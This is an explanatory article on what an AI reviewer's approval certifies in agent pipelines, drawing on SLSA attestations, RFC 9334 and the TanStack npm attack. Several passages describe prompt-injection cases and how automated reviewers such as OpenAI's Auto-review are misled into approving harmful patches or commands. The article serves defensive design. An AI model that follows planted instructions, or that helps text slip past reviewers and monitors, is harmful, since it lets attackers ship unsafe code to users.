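# What an automated reviewer's sign-off should certify in an AI agent pipeline

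## Approvals, provenance and attestations in an agent pipeline

An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which AI agents and software tools pass work to one another, with checks between some of the steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a large language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions. It can also hold an action at an approval checkpoint until a person or an automated system approves it.

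Many checkpoints in an agent pipeline now use an automated reviewer, a model or program that examines an item and returns a verdict without a person deciding. Its simplest output is an approval, a bare pass verdict that doesn't record what the reviewer checked. "Sign-off" is the wider term for the recorded statement by which a reviewer passes an item, including anything it contains about its scope (the properties, version and use it covers). The difference matters because the next agent in the chain did not see the review. It finds a field marked "approved" and acts on it, treating the approval as a claim about the item regardless of what the verdict was meant to cover.

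OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of the coding agent Codex, describes an automated reviewer. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. When Codex needs to do something outside those limits, a second agent approves or denies the request in place of the user. This reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps but rarely does.

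In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. "This task ran under Auto-review" would therefore be true of all 10,000 actions, even though no reviewer checked about 93% of them. For the 713 approved actions, the verdict covers only whether the action could run outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the feature as a guarantee of security, and report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands.

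### From a bug report to a release

Suppose a company sells a file-transfer program and maintains it with an agent pipeline. A customer files a bug report saying that uploads to their office server fail because the program rejects the server's security certificate. The customer adds that the company's support desk has confirmed that the certificate check is unnecessary on internal networks. A triage agent summarises the report in a ticket. A coding agent reads the ticket and writes a patch that skips the check for internal addresses. A reviewer model compares the patch with the ticket, checks that the tests pass, and approves the patch. A release agent, whose instructions are to ship approved patches, ships it to every customer.

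The support desk may have given that advice, the customer may have misremembered, or an attacker may want the certificate check removed. The pipeline handles all three cases the same way because no step involved asking the support desk.

From the word "approved", the release agent might wrongly infer any of the following:

- The bug report is genuine. The reviewer saw a ticket and may never have opened the report behind it.
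- The patch is safe. The reviewer found that the patch does what the ticket asks, and the ticket asked for something risky.
- A person looked. Auto-review takes over requests that would otherwise wait for a human, so an approval that used to record a person's decision may now record a model's.
- The reviewer read this exact version. The coding agent may have pushed one more change after the approval, to fix the formatting, say. An approval attached to a ticket number covers the old text and the new text equally.

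Some of these may happen to be true. The release agent can't tell, since the approval would look the same either way.

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, lost control of a release from a similar starting point. In early 2026 it used a workflow built on Anthropic's Claude to triage GitHub issues. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly steered that workflow with planted text and then poisoned a build cache to obtain publishing credentials. On February 17, 2026, someone used a still-valid token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. It installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on users' machines without asking them. The Hacker News (2026) put the exposure at about eight hours. Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious, and Cline's maintainers revoked the token and released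 a clean version.

The attacker could publish without a reviewer's approval, so the case is weak evidence about reviewers. It is better evidence about triage, because text that any stranger could file reached a component with a path to the release credentials.

### Provenance, digests and attestations

Provenance is a record of where an item came from and how it was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from source code to users. SLSA provenance identifies the entity that built a package, the process it used and the inputs. SLSA does not cover code quality or producers who intentionally ship malware, so a package with flawless provenance can still be poorly written or malicious.

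SLSA also stops tracing at "source", which it defines as an item that people directly authored or reviewed. That is sensible when people write the code. In the example, no person wrote or reviewed the patch, and a record that begins at the patch leaves out the ticket and the bug report, where the doubtful claim came in.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest. If the reviewer records the digest of what it read, the release agent can compare it with the digest of what it is about to ship and detect any late change. But the reviewer reads source code, while the release agent ships a package built from that code, and the package has its own digest. Provenance therefore has to connect the package to the reviewed source. One of SLSA's stated aims is that a review of the source should still count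 for the program users run.

An attestation is a signed statement that makes a named claim about an exactly identified item. SLSA's *Software attestations* contrasts this with signing the file itself. A signature on a file conveys only one bit of information, so the signer and the reader have to agree beforehand whether it means, for example, "we built this" or "this is fit for release", and each further meaning needs a new set of keys. An approval in an agent pipeline is ambiguous in the same way, and it often isn't signed.

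For the layout of attestations SLSA recommends in-toto, an open-source framework for making verifiable claims about how software comes into being. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the middle layer, the statement, which an outer envelope then wraps and signs. Besides a field that identifies the statement format, the parts are these:

| Part | What it holds | For the patch in the example |
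|---|---|---|
| Subject | One or more items, each with a digest and, optionally, a name | The patched source code and its digest |
| Predicate type | An identifier for the kind of claim | "Code review by a model" |
| Predicate | The details of the claim, in the layout that belongs to the type | The ticket the reviewer read, the tests that ran, the verdict |
| Signature (in the envelope) | Proof of who made the statement | A signature made with the reviewer's key |

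Software matches a statement to an item purely by digest. A renamed file therefore keeps its attestation and an edited one loses it, which is what a reviewer would want. The predicate, however, is optional, and a producer may leave it out where the predicate type already expresses the whole claim. A valid in-toto statement can thus consist of a digest, the type "reviewed" and a signature around them. That is a bare approval again, although one tied to an exact version. The format has room for scope and does not require any. (SLSA has a ready-made predicate for recording that an item passed a check, the verification summary.)

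If the signature verifies against the reviewer's public key, someone holding the reviewer's private key signed this exact statement, and nobody has altered it since. In SLSA's wording, the signature "only denotes who created the attestation". It does not prove that the predicate is true, that the reviewer opened the file, or that the reviewer still had sole control of the key. If the reviewer reaches the wrong verdict, its signature on that verdict is still valid.

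Attestations are still worth the trouble because the usual alternative is to infer from the pipeline's setup that a check took place. For example, someone might assume that a patch was reviewed because patches only reach that stage after review. SLSA's guiding principles advise against such inferences. Access rules are hard to set up correctly and harder to maintain, and people tend to end up with permissions they were never meant to have.

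### Attester, verifier and relying party

A relying party is any person, program or agent that acts on someone else's attestation. The role is one of several defined in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The document covers how one computer shows another that it is in a good state, for example before a bank's system will transact with it. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to that result and decides what to do.

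Their analogy is a passport. The citizen is the attester, a birth certificate is part of the evidence, the passport agency is the verifier and the immigration desk is the relying party. The desk does not examine the birth certificate again, but it has its own rules on whom to admit and can turn away someone with a genuine passport.

In the example, the coding agent is the attester, since it supplies the patch and an account of its testing. The reviewer model is the verifier, and the release agent is the relying party. The pipeline lacks the second policy. The release agent's only rule is "ship if approved", so the reviewer's rules for judging a patch have become the company's rules for releasing software, though nobody decided they should.

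The evidence may be poor as well. In the layered systems that Birkholz and colleagues describe, an earlier layer normally measures a component, rather than the component measuring itself. A test log written by the coding agent alone does not meet that standard, though a log from a separate build service comes closer.

In the passport model, the same result can also be presented to many relying parties. Another agent could use the approval to justify copying the patch into a second product, where "internal addresses" covers quite different machines. RFC 9334 describes an alternative, the background-check model, in which the relying party forwards the evidence to the verifier and gets back a result for the decision at hand. This requires an extra exchange, but it makes a result less likely to be reused for purposes the verifier never considered.

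In SLSA, "attester" means whoever signs the attestation, here the reviewer model, but in RFC 9334 it means the party under examination, here the coding agent. SLSA warns readers not to confuse its attestations with remote attestation, the subject of RFC 9334. A reviewer model that signs its verdict is a verifier in RFC 9334's terms, and the signed verdict is an attestation in SLSA's.

### Untrusted content and laundering

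Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party. Untrusted content is "untrusted" in the first sense, because it comes from a source the operator has not chosen to rely on. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists emails, web pages, documents and tool outputs as external content that may contain malicious instructions. The customer's report in the example is untrusted because anyone could have written it, even though most such content is harmless and most customers who file bug reports are honest.

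Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions placed in material it was only supposed to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something it later reads. Databases suffered from a comparable attack until programmers learned to keep data and instructions apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C doubts that the problem will ever be completely fixed. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls the ideal for a reviewer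 "judgment integrity", meaning that no change to the content that is irrelevant to the task should alter the verdict. Auto-review correctly denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack. Over all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure was 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the misses to cases that were not serious enough to block. An attacker who can keep filing bug reports can also try attacks that are not in the test set.

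An integrity label is a mark that travels with data and records how far the operator trusts its source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) sets out the usual scheme, which has two values, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U. Combined data takes the higher label of its inputs, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. (*Kairos* (2026) reverses the order and takes the lower label, which gives the same result.) Rewriting data does not raise its integrity. In *SPA* (2026), for example, a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity. By this rule the bug report, the ticket and the patch are all U, and so is the approval, because the reviewer derived it from the patch.

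Applied strictly, the rule would stop the company from ever shipping a fix prompted by a customer, so operators need a controlled exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The rule is also hard to implement because, as *Kairos* acknowledges, nobody yet knows how to track individual values through a language model's processing. The fallback is to label the agent's whole context, but this marks much of the agent's output as untrusted.

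Laundering occurs when a pipeline comes to treat untrusted content as trusted without new evidence to justify the change. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) formalizes this by defining the warrant of a proposition P as a pair, warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the observations behind P and I is the rules of inference that lead from them to P. A proposition is laundered when it enters a boundary, such as a tool call or a model, with weak warrant and comes out with strong warrant, although the inferences behind it have not changed. In the example, the customer wrote that the support desk had confirmed something. In the ticket this became a plain fact about certificate checks, the patch put that fact into code, and the approval made the code releasable. Throughout, O was one sentence from a stranger. If the reviewer had found the advice in the support desk's records, O would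 have grown and the stronger warrant would have been justified.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studies a narrower form called verification-status laundering. The claim that someone authorised an action survives a handoff, but the note that nobody verified the claim is weakened or lost. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss in agents that condense what they read into stored notes and lose the record of the source. Hu distinguishes verification-status laundering from prompt injection because nobody inserts anything harmful. A filter that looks for planted instructions would correctly pass the customer's bug report, which contains none.

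## How SLSA records that an item passed a check

A Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) is SLSA's format for sharing a verification result with people who did not do the checking. A verifier evaluates an item and its accompanying attestations against a policy, then signs a short statement of the result. SLSA gives two uses for it. A consumer can leave a complicated policy decision to a party it trusts, and a producer can show that verification took place without revealing confidential details, such as the name of a supplier or the presence of an embargoed security patch.

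Like the bare "approved" in the file-transfer example, a VSA therefore leaves out most of the evidence. But the VSA's omission is deliberate, and SLSA's contributors have worked out, field by field, what a relying party needs to know without that evidence.

### What each field prevents

A Verification Summary Attestation (VSA) is an in-toto statement, so it starts with a subject and its digest. The digest keeps an attacker from reusing a clean package's pass for an altered version.

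The `resourceUri` field lets a consumer detect when someone has swapped one genuine item for another, which a digest alone cannot reveal. In SLSA's example, an attacker uploads a malicious package as `repo/evil-package` and gets a valid VSA for it, because a policy about how packages are built does not detect malice (in the TanStack attack, malicious packages had valid provenance). The attacker then replaces `repo/my-package` with the malicious package and its VSA. The signature verifies and the digest matches, so the consumer can detect the swap only by comparing `resourceUri` with the name of the package it asked for.

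The `verifier` field identifies who did the check, so a consumer can refuse a VSA from an unofficial intermediary. It can also list the versions of the verifier's tools. If someone later finds a bug in one of them, the list shows which verdicts to doubt.

The `timeVerified` field records when the check took place, so a relying party can reject a verdict that is too old. The field was required in version 1.0 of the format and has been optional since 1.1. None of the required steps for checking a VSA uses it, and the format has no field for an expiry date. Age matters most when people reuse verdicts. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, the documentation for the Macaron tool, lists reusing earlier results as one purpose of its VSAs.

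The `policy` field identifies the rules that the verifier applied, so readers know what "passed" means. It must contain an address for the policy and should contain a digest of it, because the policy at that address could later be replaced with a looser one. *SLSA End-to-End With AMPEL & Friends* (2025), a guest post on SLSA's blog, describes a workflow that omits the digest. The demonstration project, Fritoto, builds from a commit only if it has a VSA of the right level. Its workflow specifies the exact commit and the signer it will accept, but identifies the policy only as a file in a repository. Anyone who can edit that file can therefore change what the check requires without editing the workflow.

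The `inputAttestations` field lists the attestations the verifier relied on. The field is optional, but a verifier that fills it in must list every attestation it used, each with a digest. This prevents the verifier from citing only favorable evidence and anyone from swapping the evidence later. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes a product that uses the field to link each summary to its own detailed policy results.

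`verificationResult` is either PASSED or FAILED. Failed items can have signed VSAs too, so a release agent that checked only for the reviewer's valid signature would ship a patch the reviewer had rejected.

SLSA grades builds from level 0 to level 3 by how well they resist tampering, and it grades source code on a separate scale. The `verifiedLevels` field records the highest level the item reached on each scale, plus any other properties the verifier confirmed. A consumer who needs a tamper-resistant build can check this field instead of relying on a pass alone, which may have been against a much weaker policy. A verifier can enter "unevaluated" to avoid claiming a level.

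Finally, `dependencyLevels` counts the other packages that the item relies on at each level. SLSA's sample VSA reports five dependencies at build level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. SLSA includes the counts because an item's own level does not cover its dependencies, though a reader could easily assume that it does. If the field is unset, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, but if it is present and empty, the item has none. Many programs turn a missing list into an empty one when they read a file, so a consumer can easily conclude that an item has no dependencies when the verifier made no claim about them.

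A separate Dependency Track, described in SLSA's *current activities*, is still a draft. It would add a signed record for each dependency an organisation takes in, showing which checks and admission policies the organisation's platform applied. The organisation would choose which scans to run.

### Signers, verifiers and delegated trust

Whoever signs the statement can write any verifier's name in it. SLSA therefore requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. In its example, GitHub may sign for GitHub's verifier and Google for Google's, but GitHub may not sign for Google's.

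Suppose the file-transfer company's triage agent has a key for signing ticket summaries, and the release agent accepts any review that names the reviewer model and is signed with a company key. Text in a bug report could then trick the triage agent into signing a passing review in the reviewer's name, and the release agent would accept it because the signature is valid and the name is right. A release agent that checked the key and name as a pair would reject the review, because the triage agent's key may not sign for the reviewer. This check can't distinguish the two agents if they share a key. SLSA similarly requires a build platform that runs in modes with different security to give each mode its own identifier, and recommends giving each its own signing identity.

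The guide to verifying source code in SLSA's *Source* also has the consumer record the highest level it will believe from each pair of signer and verifier. In one sample entry, a system claims source level 3, but the consumer trusts it only up to level 2. This limit is part of the consumer's own policy, and the release agent in the example has no such policy.

To check a VSA, a consumer must complete seven steps:

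1. Verify the signature against keys it already trusts.
2. Compare the subject's digest with the item in hand.
3. Confirm that the statement is a VSA.
4. Confirm that the verifier matches the key.
5. Compare `resourceUri` with the expected value.
6. Confirm that the result is PASSED.
7. Confirm that `verifiedLevels` contains the expected value.

How much the consumer delegates depends mostly on the last step. SLSA describes a consumer that expects only "unevaluated" there and accepts whatever the verifier passes. It compares this full delegation to traditional code signing. Another consumer requires build level 2 or higher and also relies on the verifier, but for a claim with a published definition. According to SLSA, this is as protective as checking the provenance directly. The release agent's rule, "ship if approved", fully delegates the decision to a reviewer whose policy the agent has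 never seen.

SLSA warns that a VSA gives no protection when the verifier is compromised, for example by a malicious insider. An outsider can get a similar result from a reviewer model without compromising anything, by writing text that leads it to the wrong verdict. A VSA recording that verdict would still pass all seven steps.

Delegation can also form a chain, because a VSA is itself an attestation that another verifier can take as input. The company could run a release service whose policy is "the source has a passing review" and which issues its own VSA for the finished package. A customer would then see PASSED from the release service. The customer would need `inputAttestations` to discover that the review was a model's comparison of a patch with a ticket, and the service may leave that field out. Although each VSA would be correct, the customer could mistake the second one for new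 evidence about the patch, which would be laundering in the sense defined earlier.

### The Source Track's rules for review

In November 2025 SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the specification, which added a Source Track to the existing Build Track. It covers how people write, review and manage source code. The requirements in SLSA's *Source* have four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
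| 1 | The source is in a version control system, which gives each snapshot (a "revision") a fixed identity |
| 2 | The system preserves the history of each branch and records how each revision came about |
| 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

The source control system (a platform such as GitHub, plus its settings and added tools) issues a VSA for each revision. A revision without a VSA is at level 0. The VSA should list the branches that pointed to the revision, so that a consumer who wants the release branch can detect a revision from an experimental branch.

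Two-party review was controversial. In a blog post from the drafting period, SLSA called it the strongest available control against many of the ways to slip a bad change into source code, but acknowledged that small projects find it very difficult to adopt. SLSA therefore required it only at level 4, the top level, so that projects with a single maintainer could reach the first three. To reduce the work further, the drafters suggested that reviewers focus on security-relevant properties and ignore matters like variable names. A level 4 VSA therefore does not imply that anyone judged whether the code does what it is meant to do. Larger companies have less trouble with the requirement. *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* (Smith, 2025) calls level 4 the "gold standard" for production code at the software company SAS.

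Four rules determine what such a review covers, and each would change something in the file-transfer example.

Approval applies to the final revision. If the author changes anything during the review, someone has to review the change too. A coding agent therefore can't fix the formatting after approval without another review. SLSA's *Source* also gives a stricter example control for high-security repositories, where any modification cancels every earlier approval, though the same reviewers may approve again.

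The rule is hard to follow in busy repositories. At 60 merges an hour, the main branch changes about once a minute, which leaves too little time to review a change against it. Large organisations therefore collect approved changes on a buffer branch, called a merge train, and merge them together. No person or program approves the combined revision in advance, so SLSA asks the system to attest that the result consists of the approved changes applied in order, with nothing added or removed. This claim can be checked, but it is weaker than a review, because two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. A company with many coding agents could quickly reach 60 merges an hour.

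An approval also applies to only one context, typically one repository and branch. This rule is meant to stop an attacker who copies a project, has a colluding colleague approve a change in the copy, and then presents the change to the original project as already reviewed. It would also stop another agent at the file-transfer company from citing the approval to put the patch into a second product.

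Informed review requires the system to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change will do. SLSA gives the example of an image file that contains a malicious message, where the reviewer sees only a comparison of raw binary data. In another example, one commit adds malicious code and the next removes it. The net change looks clean, but anyone with access to the repository can still check out the bad commit. A reviewer model sees only what the harness puts into its context, so if the harness cuts off a long patch, the model passes a change it has only partly seen.

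The rule covers what the system shows reviewers, but it cannot ensure that they read it. SLSA lists blind approval and the deception of reviewers with harmless-looking code as threats it does not currently address. A level 4 VSA is therefore evidence that two people approved a change they had a fair chance to inspect.

Continuity of controls means that an organisation may claim a control only from the revision at which it took effect. If the control lapses, the claim must restart from a new revision. Otherwise an administrator could switch off compulsory review, push a change, switch review on again and still claim unbroken review. VSAs do not yet record how long a control has been running, though SLSA lists this as a possible addition.

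Continuity is harder to establish with AI reviewers because a company can replace the model or rewrite its instructions while the "review required" setting stays on. SLSA requires organisations to document what each control means but does not address whether a different model counts as the same control. It is safer to treat a new model or new instructions as a new control with its own starting revision, because evidence about how well the old reviewer worked may not apply to the new one.

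### Whether an AI reviewer can be a "trusted robot"

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4's two-party rule requires two different trusted persons, either an uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. In the example, a coding agent wrote the patch and a model reviewed it, so no trusted person took part and the revision cannot meet the rule. A patch that the coding agent uploads itself needs two human reviewers, but if a developer uploads the same patch under their own name, it needs review by only one other trusted person, even if the developer has barely read it.

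The company can't use a label to avoid the two-party rules either. SLSA lets a system put the property SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED in `verifiedLevels` at any source level, but only under those same rules.

SLSA defines a role for automation, the trusted robot, which an organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts and whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". The organisation may give such a robot a permanent exception to a policy, for instance by letting it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. An early version of SLSA required human review of robots' changes but left open, in a note, whether locked-down robots should be exempt. The Source Track now allows the exemption, although the threat list in the same specification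 still recommends two-person review for changes by robots. The exemption lets a robot skip a review, but it does not make the robot's approval count towards two-person review.

An AI reviewer can meet the literal definition. A stranger who files a bug report doesn't change the reviewer's account or code. The company can put the instructions and harness under two-person control and keep the model version fixed. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company also has to trust the provider not to replace it without notice.

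But the definition protects the codebase because, in conventional automation, the code largely determines the behaviour. Input can steer the program only along paths that programmers wrote. With a language model, one person acting alone can change the verdict by writing a sentence in a ticket, without changing any code. Security Boulevard's *Coding Agents Widen Your Supply Chain Attack Surface* (2026) recommends "prompt hygiene", which means removing or separating instructions before text reaches an agent. This should make attacks harder, but it falls well short of "cannot", given that testers misled OpenAI's Auto-review into approving some commands. It also would not have helped with the customer's bug report, which contained no instructions.

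A fair objection to this reading is that SLSA names Dependabot as an example of a trusted robot, even though Dependabot also acts on material that strangers publish. Anyone who controls a package can release a new version and prompt an update, so the definition evidently allows some outside influence. Dependabot is acceptable because its task is narrow, which limits what a malicious publisher can get it to do.

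The same test could apply to an AI reviewer, based on the worst change an attacker could get it to approve. A model allowed to approve only spelling corrections in documentation might qualify, if the system enforces that limit properly. SLSA describes an attacker who evades a documentation exemption by naming a malicious program `help.md`. A model should not qualify if it is allowed to approve changes to certificate checks based on a ticket derived from a stranger's report.

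SLSA also notes that a person who controls their own account and can influence a robot account with review rights can approve their own changes. It says a common solution is to bar robots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews in those cases. Someone who can steer the reviewer model with text in their own patch can likewise get their own change approved, without stealing any credentials.

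### The bare approval as a verification summary

In place of "approved", the reviewer model in the example could issue this VSA:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject digest | The digest of the revision that contains the patch |
| Verifier | The company's patch reviewer, with the versions of the model, instructions and harness |
| Time verified | The time of the verdict |
| Resource URI | The repository of the file-transfer program |
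| Policy | "The patch does what the ticket asks and the tests pass", with a digest of the full text |
| Input attestations | The test results, signed by the build service |
| Result | PASSED |
| Verified levels | SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED and MODEL_REVIEWED_AGAINST_TICKET |
| Dependency levels | Unset |

The company created the second entry under verified levels. SLSA permits custom values that do not begin with "SLSA_". If the source control system issued the VSA, an organisation's own label would have to start with "ORG_SOURCE_", and the organisation would define what it means.

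This is much better than "approved" because the release agent can now tell that a model did the review, that the verdict applies to this exact revision, and that the policy concerned the ticket and the tests. If the release agent's own rule required a label for security review, the agent would block the patch even though the reviewer passed it. The improvement depends on that rule, since a release agent that looks only at the result will still ship the patch.

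The VSA has no field for the content that the reviewer read. `inputAttestations` comes closest, but it lists attestations, and the ticket is plain text. The company could work around this by having the triage agent sign a statement that it wrote the ticket from the bug report, giving the digest of each. The reviewer could then list that statement as an input, and anyone could trace the approval back to the customer's message. The list would still show only what the reviewer received, not whether the model took account of all of it.

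There is also no general field for what the reviewer left unexamined. A reviewer can make no claim about dependencies by leaving that field unset, or about levels by using the value "unevaluated". But the format has no standard way to record that the reviewer never opened the bug report, or that nobody asked the support desk. The company may add its own field, but consumers that follow SLSA ignore fields they do not recognise, so a release agent not built to read a "not examined" field would see only a pass.

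This is dangerous because ignoring a caveat can turn a refusal into an acceptance. SLSA advises against extra fields in build provenance that have this effect when ignored. It is safer to build the limit into the claim. A consumer that does not recognise MODEL_REVIEWED_AGAINST_TICKET will refuse the patch because it will not find the value it expects in `verifiedLevels`, but it would accept a patch with a broad label such as "REVIEWED" and a caveat elsewhere.

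The format also has no field for the reviewer's error rate. This matters little for the policies SLSA was designed for, such as "the provenance names this build platform", because two verifiers with the same inputs should reach the same answer. But a model can answer differently on two runs, and its error rate depends partly on who wrote the text it reads. In testing, Auto-review caught a larger share of prompt injections than of bad actions overall, yet a VSA from it would record an approval as PASSED in either case.

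SLSA recommends that a build platform's identifier lead to documentation on how accurate and complete its provenance is. It makes no such recommendation for verifiers, but the company could publish similar documentation for its patch reviewer, including the share of bad patches that the model misses in testing. The release agent could then set a minimum standard for reviewers. However, that share would be measured on a test set, and the reviewer could miss a far larger share of bad patches written by people who had studied it.

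## The TanStack attack, where malicious packages had valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The malicious versions came out of TanStack's own release pipeline, and their provenance had valid signatures and correctly identified the builder, the repository and the workflow. The provenance did not show whether TanStack intended to publish them.

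The TanStack attack involved no AI reviewer, but it matters for AI reviewers because an outsider managed to sign malicious packages with a build service's identity, and a language model is harder to isolate than a build service.

### How outside code reached the release build

TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a repository. One workflow measured how a proposed change would affect package size. It built changes proposed by strangers without waiting for a maintainer's approval. Another published new versions after a maintainer merged a change. The two workflows shared a cache, a store of downloaded files kept so that jobs don't have to fetch them again.

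TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence (times in UTC):

1. At about 10:49 the attacker opened a pull request, which is a proposed change, from a copy of the repository. By 11:11 it contained malicious code, which the size workflow ran.
2. The code altered the downloaded files. At 11:29 the workflow saved them to the cache under the key that the release workflow would look up.
3. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request so that it showed no changed files, then closed it. The cache entry stayed.
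4. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate fix. The release workflow started, restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code.
5. That code read an identity token from the memory of the process running the job and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

The token worked because npm lets a project name a workflow as its "trusted publisher". The workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token from GitHub, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived npm credential. The attacker stole no npm credentials and, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), did not modify the publishing workflow.

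A minute after the first merge, a second merge started another run, which published a second malicious version of each package. The malware collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it, then republished other packages the victim maintained. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a breach confined to the company's GitHub environment. Intruders used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a security company, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026).

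The size workflow included a precaution against this kind of attack. According to a comment in the file, the aim was to keep the job that built strangers' code "untrusted with read-only permissions". But those permissions did not govern cache writes, for which GitHub used a separate token. The job could therefore change the cache, even though it could not change the repository.

*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) points out that nothing in GitHub's interface showed that a job processing untrusted input had written a cache entry. In terms of integrity labels, data labelled U went into the cache and came out unlabelled, and the release workflow treated it as T. An earlier attacker had used the same route to put a cryptocurrency miner into two releases of Ultralytics, a Python package.

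TanStack afterwards removed the dangerous trigger and switched off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. GitHub then changed its Actions service so that workflows that outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

### What the provenance recorded and what readers inferred

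Each entry that the provenance contained was true, but each suggests something further that was false:

| Recorded in the provenance | What a reader might infer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Builder: a GitHub-hosted machine | Only TanStack's build ran on it | The attacker's code ran there too |
| Repository: TanStack/router | The package contains that project's code and nothing else | The attacker added a script of about 2.3 MB |
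| Workflow: the release workflow on the main branch | The workflow's publish step released the package | The workflow skipped that step, and the attacker's code uploaded the package |

SLSA's analysis of the attack calls these attestations indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. Build provenance has no field for what the producer meant to release, and a build platform would have no way to fill one in.

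The attacker also listed the malicious commit's author as "claude", with an invented email address. The commit had no connection to Anthropic's model, and the false name played no part in the signing. Git, the version control software, accepts any author name that a user types. If a company relaxed its checks for commits by a known coding agent, and recognised the agent by its author name, an attacker could get the relaxed checks by typing that name.

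More malicious packages with valid provenance appeared after the TanStack attack and GitHub's changes. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case.

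### Build levels 2 and 3

Several press reports described the TanStack packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but disputes the level.

SLSA's *Build* defines the levels by the tampering they protect against. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which exposes any tampering that happens after the build. Signed provenance also helps against impostors who register a similar package, since they cannot produce provenance from the real repository. Forging level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, though one that "may be easy to perform". Level 3 protects against tampering during the build by requiring the platform to isolate builds from one another and from its own secrets.

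SLSA identifies three isolation rules that the attack violated:

- A build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The size workflow did this to the release workflow.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. The release build could read the identity token that npm and the signing service accepted.
- A build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build. The attacker's files waited in the cache for nearly eight hours.

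npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, so the press reports were wrong about the level. The mistake is an easy one, because a valid signature looks the same at either level. Under SLSA's principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts", an engineer first analyses the build platform and decides up to which level to trust its keys. Software can then check signatures automatically, but it relies on that earlier analysis and cannot replace it.

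The SLSA project benefits from this argument, because it attributes the attack to a failure to follow the specification and not to a flaw in it. The argument still holds for this attack, because the poisoned cache was a necessary step according to TanStack, and a platform that followed the first rule would have blocked that step.

Level 3 would not have made the whole pipeline safe, because the size workflow's trigger lies outside SLSA's scope and an attacker could have used it to steal other credentials without touching a build. Moving from level 2 to level 3 means that consumers have to trust the platform instead of every developer who can influence the pipeline. On GitHub, however, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow written by others, so consumers also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

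### Evidence, policy and the failed runs

SLSA distinguishes evidence of what happened from the policy for deciding whether that was good enough. Provenance is evidence. The consumer, or a verifier acting for the consumer, has to supply the policy.

A common policy is to accept a package only if it comes from the expected builder, repository and workflow. This is much better than accepting any valid signature, because it catches packages built elsewhere. But it would have passed all 84 malicious versions, since the attacker was working inside the expected build. A policy on source code review would probably have passed them too, because the maintainers had merged legitimate changes and the attacker's code never entered the main branch. A verification summary based on both policies would have recorded PASSED, and every statement in it would have been accurate.

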